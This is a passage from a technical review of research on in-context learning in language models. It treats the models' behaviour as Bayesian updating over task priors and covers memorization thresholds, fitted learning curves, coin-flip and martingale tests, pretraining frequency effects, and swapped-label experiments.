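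That seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues, whose narrow networks failed because they lacked capacity. A likely explanation is that their tasks shared no features, so a network that dropped a rare task's features had no others it could use for that task. Dice differ only in their probabilities, so a transformer that counts faces can predict any of them fairly well.

The two methods can coexist in one transformer. At high diversity, the hidden states for new tasks lay almost at right angles to the directions for the major tasks. For dice, removing the directions used for new tasks erased 96% of the transformer's gain from the prompt on those tasks but only 4% of its gain on the major ones. Removing the major tasks' directions erased more than the whole gain on the major tasks but only 12% of the gain on new ones.

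A general method lets related tasks pool their prior weight. Suppose the 0.2 coin supplies 90% of the sequences, and 1,000 coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1 share the other 10%. A coin with a bias near 0.8 supplies only 0.01% of the sequences, so on its own it would need about 10.9 flips to overtake the 0.2 coin. But a predictor that treats all 1,000 coins as one family, with a combined weight of 10%, starts favoring that family after about three flips of the 0.8 coin. By then its predictions are already well above 0.2, although it has not singled out any one coin. A rare task that resembles no other benefits little from this pooling.

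### Memorizing tasks or learning their family

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* reported this shift in 2023, using equally common linear regression tasks with eight coefficients each. The main transformer trained on 128 million sequences and had 0 to 15 solved examples for each prediction. The effect of more data per task reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More data brought the transformer closer to the ideal predictor for the training tasks below the threshold, but closer to ridge regression, the ideal predictor for the whole family of tasks, above it.

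At the standard amount of training, the threshold corresponded to between 3,900 and 7,800 sequences per task. It was higher for larger networks and lower with stronger *weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights. Because all the tasks were equally common, adding a task also made the others rarer, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of diversity from that of frequency.

Even so, memorizing the training tasks would have given a lower training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains the transformer's choice as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A memorizing predictor must contain the details of every training task, while a generalizing predictor needs only the rule for the family. If networks favor simpler solutions, the generalizing predictor starts with an advantage, which the memorizing predictor's lower loss gradually overcomes. After $N$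 training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is than the generalizing predictor's, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimated the complexities by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformers' predictions.

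The equation has the same form as the log odds between two tasks in a prompt, with complexity in place of the prior and training data in place of examples. But here the evidence grows more slowly than the amount of data. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed for the memorizing predictor to take over. More tasks make memorizing more complex, and in the experiments the time before the memorizing predictor took over grew faster than the number of tasks. A transformer can therefore generalize first and memorize later, a pattern known as *transience*.

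The equation closely predicted the transformers' outputs using three fitted numbers for all 11 training runs in a setting. In linear regression, it accounted for an average of 97% of the variation. Wider networks memorized more readily, which the equation represents with a smaller $\beta$. Because the researchers fitted $\beta$ after seeing the networks' behavior, the smaller value describes the effect of width but doesn't explain it.

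These experiments also used equally common training tasks. If each task could be stored or left out independently of the others, storing one that is ten times rarer would reduce average loss by only a tenth as much but take about as much information. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the same equation would suggest that the network needs a hundred times as much training before storing the rarer task is worthwhile.

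### How much data memorizing takes

Cagnetta and Christensen derive how much data each method needs from the properties of the data itself, without fitting any parameters. In their model, each document comes from one of $D$ equally common topics, and a topic is a fixed set of probabilities for $K$ words. The corpus contains $N$ documents of $T$ words each.

A predictor that knows the topics only has to identify the right one, and the number of words this takes grows with $\ln D$. A general predictor estimates the word probabilities from the prompt by adding one to each word's count. This works for any topic but needs many more words. With a vocabulary of 64 words, it still loses about 0.05 nats per word after 640 words. So if a model hasn't learned a topic, the number of words it needs depends mainly on vocabulary size and much less on how rare the topic is.

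The general predictor is easier to learn because every document helps to train it. It needs about $K^2$ numbers, however many topics there are. The *specialised* predictor needs $K-1$ numbers for each topic, and each document helps with only one topic. With enough training data, an ideal learner's average extra loss compared with a predictor that already knows the topics is

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}.$$

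With 512 topics, a 32-word vocabulary and 128-word documents, reducing this loss to 0.01 nats per word takes about 6,200 documents, or 12 per topic. The general rule becomes useful earlier because it requires estimating only 1,024 numbers, compared with 15,872 for the topics.

One-layer transformers trained on such data matched both predictions. They needed the same amount of data to learn the general rule regardless of the number of topics. The extra loss on the training topics then fell in inverse proportion to the number of training words per topic parameter. As the transformers specialised, their predictions for new topics got worse. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that, with enough data, this is inevitable unless something limits the network or its training.

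The 2023 threshold therefore looks less permanent. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also found a slow drift toward memorizing, even with very diverse tasks. In Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, the general method lasts for an amount of data proportional to the number of topics, but the other paper found that the training time grew faster than that. The difference may arise because Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the best training settings at each corpus size, whereas the other paper measured when a network switched to memorizing during a run.

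If the topics had unequal frequencies, an ideal learner would specialise in the common ones first. A topic with share $\pi$ supplies about $\pi NT$ training words, so its extra loss would be about $(K-1)/(2\pi NT)$. To reach the same accuracy on a topic a hundred times rarer, the learner would need a corpus a hundred times as large. Adding rare topics also makes the corpus more diverse, which can help with unfamiliar tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* describes such a trade-off for heavy-tailed priors.

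### Classes with a Zipf distribution

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied the effect of unequal frequencies by training transformers to classify images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed several labeled images, followed by an image to classify. A transformer could find the label among the examples in the prompt or use one stored in its weights. Researchers call the second method *in-weight learning*.

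When all the character classes were equally common, the transformers tended to either store labels during training or learn them from the prompt, with one ability coming at the expense of the other. Having many classes favored learning from the prompt, because each class appeared too rarely for its label to be easy to store. When class frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent near one, the same transformer could store labels for common classes and still use the prompt to classify characters it had never seen in training.

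*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the division with a simplified model that chooses between a predictor stored in the weights and one that reads the prompt. When a class has few training examples, the stored predictor is unreliable, so the model does better using the prompt. As training supplies more examples of the class, the stored predictor improves, and the model may stop using the prompt for that class even when the prompt contains the answer.

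## Priors estimated from how language models respond to examples

For most deployed language models, outsiders cannot count the tasks in the training data, and even the developer would have to decide which text belongs to which task. Researchers can still fit a prior by measuring how the model's answers change as they add examples to the prompt, then inferring the starting odds.

### Reading a prior from a learning curve

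A researcher can plot the probability that a model assigns to the right answer against the number of examples in the prompt. If the model is weighing two tasks, the curve starts near the probability of that answer under the more common task. It rises around the point where the two tasks become equally likely, then levels off at the probability under the task in the prompt. A late rise can mean that the prompted task had a low prior or that each example provides weak evidence. The steepness of the rise helps distinguish these explanations, because weak evidence also makes the rise gradual.

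Arora and colleagues fit the curve

$$p(n)=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}},$$

where $\rho^+$ is the fitted prior of the task in the prompt and $\rho^-$ that of the alternatives. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities that the task and the alternatives give to the right answer. The formula is the usual posterior-weighted average of the two, with one added number, $K$, which scales how much each example counts. The evidence per example is therefore $K\ln(P^+/P^-)$.

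For example, let $P^+ = 0.9$, $P^- = 0.3$, $K = 1$ and the prior be 1%. Before any examples, the right answer has a probability of 30.6%. Each example triples the odds on the task. The crossover comes after 4.2 examples, when the right answer's probability is 60%, halfway between $P^-$ and $P^+$. If $K$ were 0.5, the crossover would come after 8.4 examples.

$K$ can differ from 1 even for an ideal predictor, which counts each token once. This is because a ten-token example supplies evidence at every token, while $P^+$ and $P^-$ describe only the token whose probability the researcher records.

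### A check on known priors

Arora and colleagues tested the method against known priors by training transformers on GINC, whose five sources are equally common. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, and were closer to uniform when each example was longer. $K$ also rose with example length, as it should if longer examples carry more evidence. Because the true priors were all equal, this test can't show whether the method would recover a ratio of 99 to 1.

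They also fitted the curve to the first 5% of the examples and used it to predict the rest. The average error, as a fraction of the average probability, was 0.049 for this curve and 0.062 for a power law, which assumes that the loss falls as a power of the number of examples. The results in the table are averages over models with 3 to 16 layers.

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Error of the Bayesian curve | Error of the power law |
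|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian curve does better only when it has very few examples to work from, and even that advantage depends on a simplification. With five tasks, the main version has 16 parameters because it uses one value of $P^-$ where the full version uses a separate value for each competing task. The full version has 31 parameters and fits complete curves slightly better, but its error in predicting from the first 5% is 0.182.

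### Gemma and Llama

Arora and colleagues then fitted the curves to results from seven instruction-tuned models in the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks included judging whether statements were true and answering multiple-choice questions about logic. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.168 for the power law, 0.164 for a version of the power law that levels off at both ends, and 0.160 for a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of examples. Most differences were not statistically significant.

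None of the three alternative curves includes a prior over tasks, so a good fit by the Bayesian curve is only weak evidence that the model has one. Arora and colleagues claim only that Bayesian inference is compatible with the behavior they measured. They also report that further training changed the fitted prior more than it changed how the models responded to examples.

### Evidence that grows more slowly than the examples

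Bigelow and colleagues model the log odds directly:

$$\ln\frac{w_B(N)}{w_A(N)}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the fitted prior log odds, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. If $\alpha$ is zero, every example adds $\gamma$ nats, as in the ordinary crossover formula. If $\alpha$ is above zero, later examples add less, so with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 1, the first example adds 1 nat and the hundredth adds 0.05. Bigelow and colleagues adopt this form because earlier studies found that a language model's loss on successive examples falls as a power law.

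The crossover count becomes

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $b = -\ln R$, the count grows as a power of the logarithm of the imbalance ratio. The table uses $\gamma=1$ throughout and $\alpha=0.5$ as an illustrative value.

| Imbalance ratio | Crossover, α = 0 | 95% weight, α = 0 | Crossover, α = 0.5 | 95% weight, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 26 |
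| 99 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 21 | 57 |
| 999 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 48 | 97 |
| 9,999 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 85 | 148 |

Raising the ratio from 99 to 9,999 doubles the crossover count when evidence grows linearly but quadruples it when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The number of examples needed to go from 50% to 95% also increases with the imbalance, because a rarer task reaches its crossover later, when each example adds less evidence. Small errors in $\alpha$ also change the crossover count substantially. At a ratio of 9,999, it is 40 examples if $\alpha$ is 0.4 and 257 if $\alpha$ is 0.6.

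### Shifting the prior without retraining

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement, and all the answers matched one persona, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. To vary the starting odds, they used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden state. They assumed that this shifts the log odds in proportion to the vector's strength $m$, so $b$ in the crossover formula becomes $b+am$.

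For each model and persona, the researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the model's average answers at 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. They then predicted the results for strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and observed crossover counts was 0.97. It was also 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Changing a task's share of the training data also changes how well the model learns the task. This experiment avoids that problem because steering leaves the model's weights alone, and the crossover still moved much as the formula predicts. The match holds only within a limited range, since very strong steering pushed the answers toward chance. It also doesn't establish that the vector acts on a prior. A prior and a constant amount of evidence add to the log odds in the same way, so the model's behavior would be the same in either case.

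Two further tests used different tasks. One covered traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, and the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.87. The other used sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative, but with the three labels permuted. The correlation was 0.96, and the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, began to match a persona after only a few examples. A larger model might start with a higher prior for the persona or get more evidence from each example, and the speed of the change alone doesn't show which.

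Averaging across prompts could partly explain the slow growth of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over 100 random prompts at each length, and they note that it fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 against a task in every prompt, and each example adds 1 nat in half of the prompts and 0.25 nats in the other half. The log odds of the average probability rise by 3.8 nats over the first five examples, by 1.0 over the next five and by 1.2 over the ten after that. Later examples appear to add less evidence, even though every example within a prompt adds the same amount.

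### Biased coins in trained language models

The ideal update is easy to calculate for coin flips. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several open models 50 variants of an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of *heads* and *tails*. Every model gave heads the higher probability. Base models, which have no instruction tuning, usually kept heads at about 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models followed the stated bias somewhat better, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

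The models' preference for heads is wrong for coins, but it may reflect how often *heads* and *tails* appear in text. Some of the models' vocabularies have no single token for *tails*, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the word was scarce in the training data.

Showing the model flips in the prompt worked better than describing the bias. Three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the right probabilities, but even 100 didn't remove the error completely. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger ones were no better at using the flips.

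The number of flips needed to correct a model's initial 70% preference for heads depends on how strong that preference is, which can be measured only from how the model's predictions change. The preference could be as strong as if the model had already seen seven heads and three tails, or as weak as if it had seen 0.7 of a head and 0.3 of a tail. After three tails, a model with the strong preference still gives heads a 54% probability, while one with the weak preference gives it 18%.

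Gupta and colleagues tested language models on sequences of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which assumes a fixed coin, adapted too slowly to match the models. Multiplying all earlier counts by a discount factor before adding each new flip matched them better. The best factor was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, an effective memory of about eight flips, and 0.33 for OLMoE, a memory of about one and a half. Instruction tuning lowered the factor for Llama and Gemma but raised it for Mistral.

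They conclude that the models' errors come mostly from poor priors, not faulty updates. But if a coin's bias never changes, discounting old flips is itself a faulty update. Discounting makes sense only if the model expects the bias to change, and that expectation is part of its prior.

The discount also makes the crossover earlier or later, depending on what the model discounts. With no discount, the crossover for the 0.8 and 0.2 coins at a ratio of 99 comes after about 5.5 flips. With a factor of 0.88, it comes after about 4.0 flips if the discount applies to the prior as well as the flips, as in Gupta and colleagues' rule, and after about 8.5 if it applies only to the flips. When only the flips are discounted, their evidence can never average more than about 6.9 nats, so a task with prior odds longer than 1,024 to 1 against it would usually remain the less probable one, however long the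 prompt.

### Different priors, nearly the same curve

Even if the Bayesian curve has the right form, the data may not determine its starting odds. The table shows two versions of Arora and colleagues' curve that both level off at 90%. In version A, the two tasks start with even odds, the wrong task gives the right answer a probability of 10%, and each example adds 0.5 nats. In version B, the odds start at 4 to 1 against the task in the prompt, the wrong task gives the right answer a probability of 40%, and each example adds 0.73 nats.

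| Examples | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| 6 | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 88.6% | 89.4% |

The two versions never differ by more than 2.7 percentage points, even though the fitted prior is 50% in one and 20% in the other, and the fitted $K$ differs by a factor of four. If the answers from different prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 points, so the two versions would be hard to tell apart.

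The ambiguity arises because the curve is already rising when the prompt contains no examples. This is less of a problem for a rare task, whose curve starts flat. The height of the flat stretch shows how much probability the wrong task gives to the right answer. If the evidence grows linearly, the length of the flat stretch and the steepness of the rise then determine the odds. If $\alpha$ is free to vary, a late crossover could again come from either a low prior or fading evidence.

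A curve that never rises provides almost no information about the prior. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, all four curves for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B have the same error to four decimal places. The fitted $K$ is 1.54 for that model and 0.033 for the base version. Because the curves are so uninformative, this gap probably doesn't reflect a real difference in how the two versions use examples.

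### What else the starting odds contain

If the fit does determine the starting odds, they still needn't match the pretraining data. A rough way to divide them up is

$$b=-\ln R+F+T,$$

where $F$ is the evidence from the prompt's format and wording, and $T$ is the change caused by training after pretraining. A fitted value of −4.6 could mean a ratio of 99 with no other influence, or a ratio of 9,999 with a format that favors the task by 4.6 nats. A question that asks whether the model would make a certain statement already favors some personas over others before the first answer. A chat model has also had extensive training on how to answer such questions.

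Comparing two fits can remove some of these terms. If the fits use the same model and task and differ only in format, the unknown ratio cancels and the change in $b$ measures the change in $F$. Similarly, the steering experiment is better evidence for shifts in the starting odds than for their absolute level.

In their version of $b$, Bigelow and colleagues treat the probability of a persona's answer as the probability of the persona itself. But an ordinary speaker and a persona will agree on some questions. If they agree on 20% of them, the persona's answers start with an average probability of at least about 20%, and the fitted log odds come out near −1.4 even if the persona's prior probability is one in a million. For the same reason, the curve's halfway point may not be where the persona's posterior weight overtakes the alternative's. Arora and colleagues' curve allows for such agreement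 through $P^-$, but this adds another number to fit.

### Is there a prior to find?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, raise a more basic objection. They consider *exchangeable* data, whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. By de Finetti's theorem, under mild conditions, a predictor treats its data as exchangeable exactly when its predictions come from some prior over fixed sources. A model that doesn't treat the flips as exchangeable therefore has no such prior to estimate.

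Exchangeability implies the *martingale property*, which is easier to test. Suppose a model has seen some coin flips and then generates several more. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction.

The two-coin predictor with a 1% prior on the 0.8 coin meets this condition. Its probability of heads moves from 20.6% to 22.3% if it generates a head and to 20.2% if it generates a tail. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often it generates heads and tails, is still 20.6%.

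Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial tasks. If a model is doing Bayesian inference, its average prediction should stay the same as it generates more data. In their main illustration, this held over short generated sequences, but the average prediction drifted over longer ones. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian inference requires. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

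Only some of the formulas fitted to behavior pass this test. Gupta and colleagues' discounted rule passes, even though it gives recent flips more weight and so doesn't treat the flips as exchangeable. Passing is therefore not enough to establish a prior over fixed coins. A rule that underweights evidence fails the test. If the two-coin predictor above gave each flip half its proper weight, one generated flip would lower the 0.8 coin's average probability from 1% to 0.81%. Evidence that fades as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula would generally cause a drift as well, so their formula describes updating that resembles Bayesian inference but doesn't quite meet its requirements.

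A failure also shows less than Falck and colleagues' conclusion suggests. It rules out a prior over fixed coins, but not a prior over richer sources in which order matters. Order matters in most text, so a model trained on text may have learned to expect patterns even in a list of coin flips. An ideal predictor for such text would fail the test too. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives its prior over tasks from exchangeability, and stresses that exchangeability is an assumption about the data, not the network.

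### Replies and newer tests

In *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) accept that transformers violate the martingale property but argue that the models' predictions can still be optimal in information-theoretic terms. Both can be true because a small inconsistency adds very little to the loss. A wrong prior for a rare task also adds very little, so their argument is a better defense of the models' average performance than of any particular fitted prior.

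Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *From Drift to Coherence* that Falck and colleagues' tasks were artificial. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then steadied. Starting the list of earlier answers with five that the model had generated separately removed most of the drift.

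Steady averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A model that copied the mix of answers in its prompt might also produce them. The drift also differs in timing from the one Falck and colleagues found, coming early rather than late.

Early drift is the more troublesome kind when estimating a prior, because the starting odds most affect the first few predictions. For the 0.8 and 0.2 coins at a ratio of 99, the deficit disappears after about 5.5 flips. If a model's predictions also shift over its first five answers for reasons unrelated to evidence, fitting a curve will wrongly attribute part of that shift to the prior or the evidence. A researcher could estimate the size of this drift by adding answers the model generated itself, which carry no information about the task, and comparing the resulting change with the change caused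 by the same number of real examples.

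## Corpus counts and examples that contradict pretraining

A prior fitted to a model's behavior would be more convincing if it matched how often the task appears in the training data. Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can count tasks in it, but most have counted numbers and words instead. Other researchers have tested priors by giving a model examples that contradict what it learned in pretraining, such as positive reviews labeled "negative", and recording how its answers change.

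### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

GPT-J-6B is an open language model trained on the Pile, a public text dataset. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile and then asked GPT-J arithmetic questions. With two multiplication examples in the prompt, the model was 77.6 percentage points more accurate on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth, even though the rarer numbers appeared millions of times.

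Some questions named the operation, while in others a # sign replaced it and the model had to infer it from the examples. The table gives GPT-J's overall accuracy and the accuracy gap between frequent and infrequent numbers, both in percentage points. For the time conversions, frequency means how often the number and the unit appear close together.

| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
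|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, named | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition, named | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Multiplication, hidden | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 39.6 |
| Addition, hidden | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

If low priors caused these gaps, more examples should close them. Only the gap for decades to years closes, which was unavoidable once accuracy reached 100%. The gap for named multiplication hardly changes. The word "times" already identifies the task, so the examples add little information about which task it is. Most likely, GPT-J has learned some products better than others. In the mixture's notation, frequency is affecting the task's learned probabilities $\hat p_k$, not its weight $w_k$.

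The hidden operations seem to give better evidence of priors, since the model has to identify the task. With 16 examples, accuracy on hidden addition is about 30% of accuracy on named addition. If GPT-J chose to add equally often whatever the number in the question, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers should also be about 30% of the gap for named addition, or 5 points, but it is 38.5 points.

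Poor knowledge of sums could still explain this, because it can make a model look as if it hasn't recognised the task. Suppose the examples raise the posterior weight of addition to 30%. If the model assigns the correct sum a 95% probability under addition, that answer gets about 28% overall and may well be the most probable. If it assigns only 40%, the answer gets 12% and can easily be less probable than an answer from another operation.

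Frequent numbers may also be easier to multiply, because small and round numbers are common in text. GPT-J's accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, which are a better-matched pair, but Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) compared common and rare variants of the same task, which keeps the difficulty more nearly equal. For example, shifting every letter of a message by 13 places is a familiar way to hide spoilers online, while shifting by 12 is just as simple but rare. Even with a perfectly matched pair, the model has had more practice on the common variant, so a gap in accuracy could reflect knowledge instead of the prior. To separate the two, a researcher would have to keep adding in-context examples until accuracy stopped rising, and then attribute any remaining gap to knowledge.

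### Counting words instead of tasks

Huang and colleagues point out that a natural task is hard to count because it appears in many forms. Translation, for example, occurs in dictionaries, subtitles and bilingual menus, and a search for the word "translate" would miss most of it. They therefore inserted made-up tasks into OLMo's training text at known frequencies. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to count natural tasks in an open corpus and compare the counts with the number of in-context examples a model needs for each task, though one may exist.

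Newer studies count words or estimate their frequency. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models trained on different public corpora and measures how predictable a benchmark's words are from their frequencies in each corpus. The table shows its results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for a 3.36-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens. Lower entropy means the corpus matches the benchmark's words more closely.

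| Training corpus | Entropy, bits per word | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 73.7% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 70.2% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 60.8% |

Both columns rank the corpora in the same order, but the differences aren't proportional. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM differ by 0.35 bits and 3.5 points of accuracy, while DCLM and C4 differ by 0.10 bits and 9.4 points. The corpora also differ in the topics their documents explain and the quality of the explanations, and the prompts contained no examples, so these results don't reveal a prior over tasks.

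Token frequency can affect performance even when the task is only to repeat a pattern. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested this on Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters. It estimated each token's frequency from its position in the tokenizer's vocabulary, where common tokens tend to come first. The models repeated patterns of rarer tokens less reliably. The rule was the same for every token, so the simplest explanation is that the models handle rare tokens badly, although they might also assign repetition a lower prior probability when the tokens are rare.

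*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) looked for effects of pretraining frequency inside two models, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. It measured how well a linear map could reproduce the step from a subject, such as John Lennon, to a related object, such as the Beatles. These measurements helped predict how often the terms occurred in the training data, even when a predictor fitted on one model was applied to the other. Frequency therefore affects how a model represents a fact, and counts alone cannot separate this change in knowledge from a change in the prior.

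### Swapped labels and model size

Swapping the labels in the examples largely rules out missing knowledge as a reason for failure. A model that can tell good reviews from bad ones knows enough to call the good ones "negative", so if it fails to, it must be having trouble adopting the new rule. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) tested this on six binary classification tasks, with 16 examples per class. It scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the swapped examples perfectly would score close to 0%.

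The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with every label swapped. Among Google's PaLM models, the one whose accuracy dropped most fell to 31%. Small models changed much less and often stayed above 50%, and even the largest GPT-3 model only fell to about the level of guessing. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the comparison with 16 examples in total and also found that swapped labels affected larger models more, for both chat and base models.

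Larger models probably have stronger priors about what "positive" means, so a difference in priors would predict the opposite. As a control, the 2023 paper replaced the labels with *foo* and *bar*, which have no meaning to overcome. Small models did much worse with these labels than with ordinary ones, while large models did only slightly worse. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter model did well. Small models evidently got little evidence from each example, whether or not the labels contradicted their priors.

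Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, made PaLM better at learning the labels *foo* and *bar* from examples, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But none of the tuned models, called Flan-PaLM, followed swapped labels more often than guessing would, even when every example was swapped. Tuning had also made the labels' ordinary meanings harder to override, as a stronger prior would.

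In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) reversed much of this loss by training Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, replacing each dataset's labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. Although this training contained no swapped labels, the models then followed swapped labels 26.5 to 34.0 points more often, depending on size, returning them to about the level of the original PaLM models. On average they still did no better than guessing, though they did much better on some datasets.

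In terms of the mixture, this training adds sequences in which only the examples define the labels, so it should raise the prior weight of all such rules, including those that swap labels. The training also made the examples more informative. With arbitrary labels and no instructions, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 44.2%, barely above the 42.4% expected from guessing, to 52.8%, but its accuracy on tasks with ordinary labels fell by 6 to 7 points. The results don't show how much of the gain on swapped labels came from the prior and how much from the evidence.

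### An override rate that is always zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, makes the much stronger claim that few-shot prompts cannot override the meanings of labels in models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. He gave eight open models of this size up to eight examples with inverted labels and reported a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task.

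The rate had to be zero. It counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted label, and every inversion in the study changes all the labels, so no answer can match both. A model would score zero whether it followed the inverted examples perfectly or ignored them. If an inversion left one label unchanged, the rate could be higher, but only because of correct answers with that label, which don't require the model to override its prior.

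The accuracies in the same paper are more informative. On the two-label tasks, every readable answer that isn't correct follows the inverted rule, so the share of inverted answers is 100% minus the accuracy. The table shows this share for SST-2, a set of film reviews.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
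| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

After eight examples, the base version of Llama already gives the inverted answer more often than the true one, and the values in all five rows are still rising when the test stops. The prompts also began with an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which is extra evidence for the labels' usual meanings. A crossover beyond eight examples would therefore not be surprising.

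*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) is also evidence against a fixed limit on small models. It reports gains on label-flipped tasks for every model it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters and some that don't rely on attention alone. Adding examples increased the gains most in models that use self-attention.

Size doesn't guarantee success either. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B on whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point, with the labels *yes* and *no* swapped. The model at first did worse than guessing, presumably because it often solved the puzzle and then gave the usual answer. Examples in the prompt helped little, while training on the same kind of examples helped much more. There seems to be no published test of swapped labels with many examples on a leading 2026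 model, though one may exist.

### Separating the prior from the evidence

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured both quantities on the same prompts. They gave twelve examples of tasks such as telling animals from food to three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt appeared once with ordinary labels and once with the labels swapped. Their *margin* is the log probability of the label that the examples support minus that of the other label.

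For an ideal predictor choosing between the ordinary and the swapped rule, the evidence adds to the margin in both prompts, while the prior adds to it when the labels are ordinary and subtracts from it when they are swapped. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the evidence, and half the difference is the prior log odds. The table gives the results in nats. The last two columns come from subtracting the reported values.

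| Model | Margin, ordinary labels | Part from the examples | Part from word meaning | Margin, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.4 | 2.86 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 5.4 | 2.67 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.9 | 2.71 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

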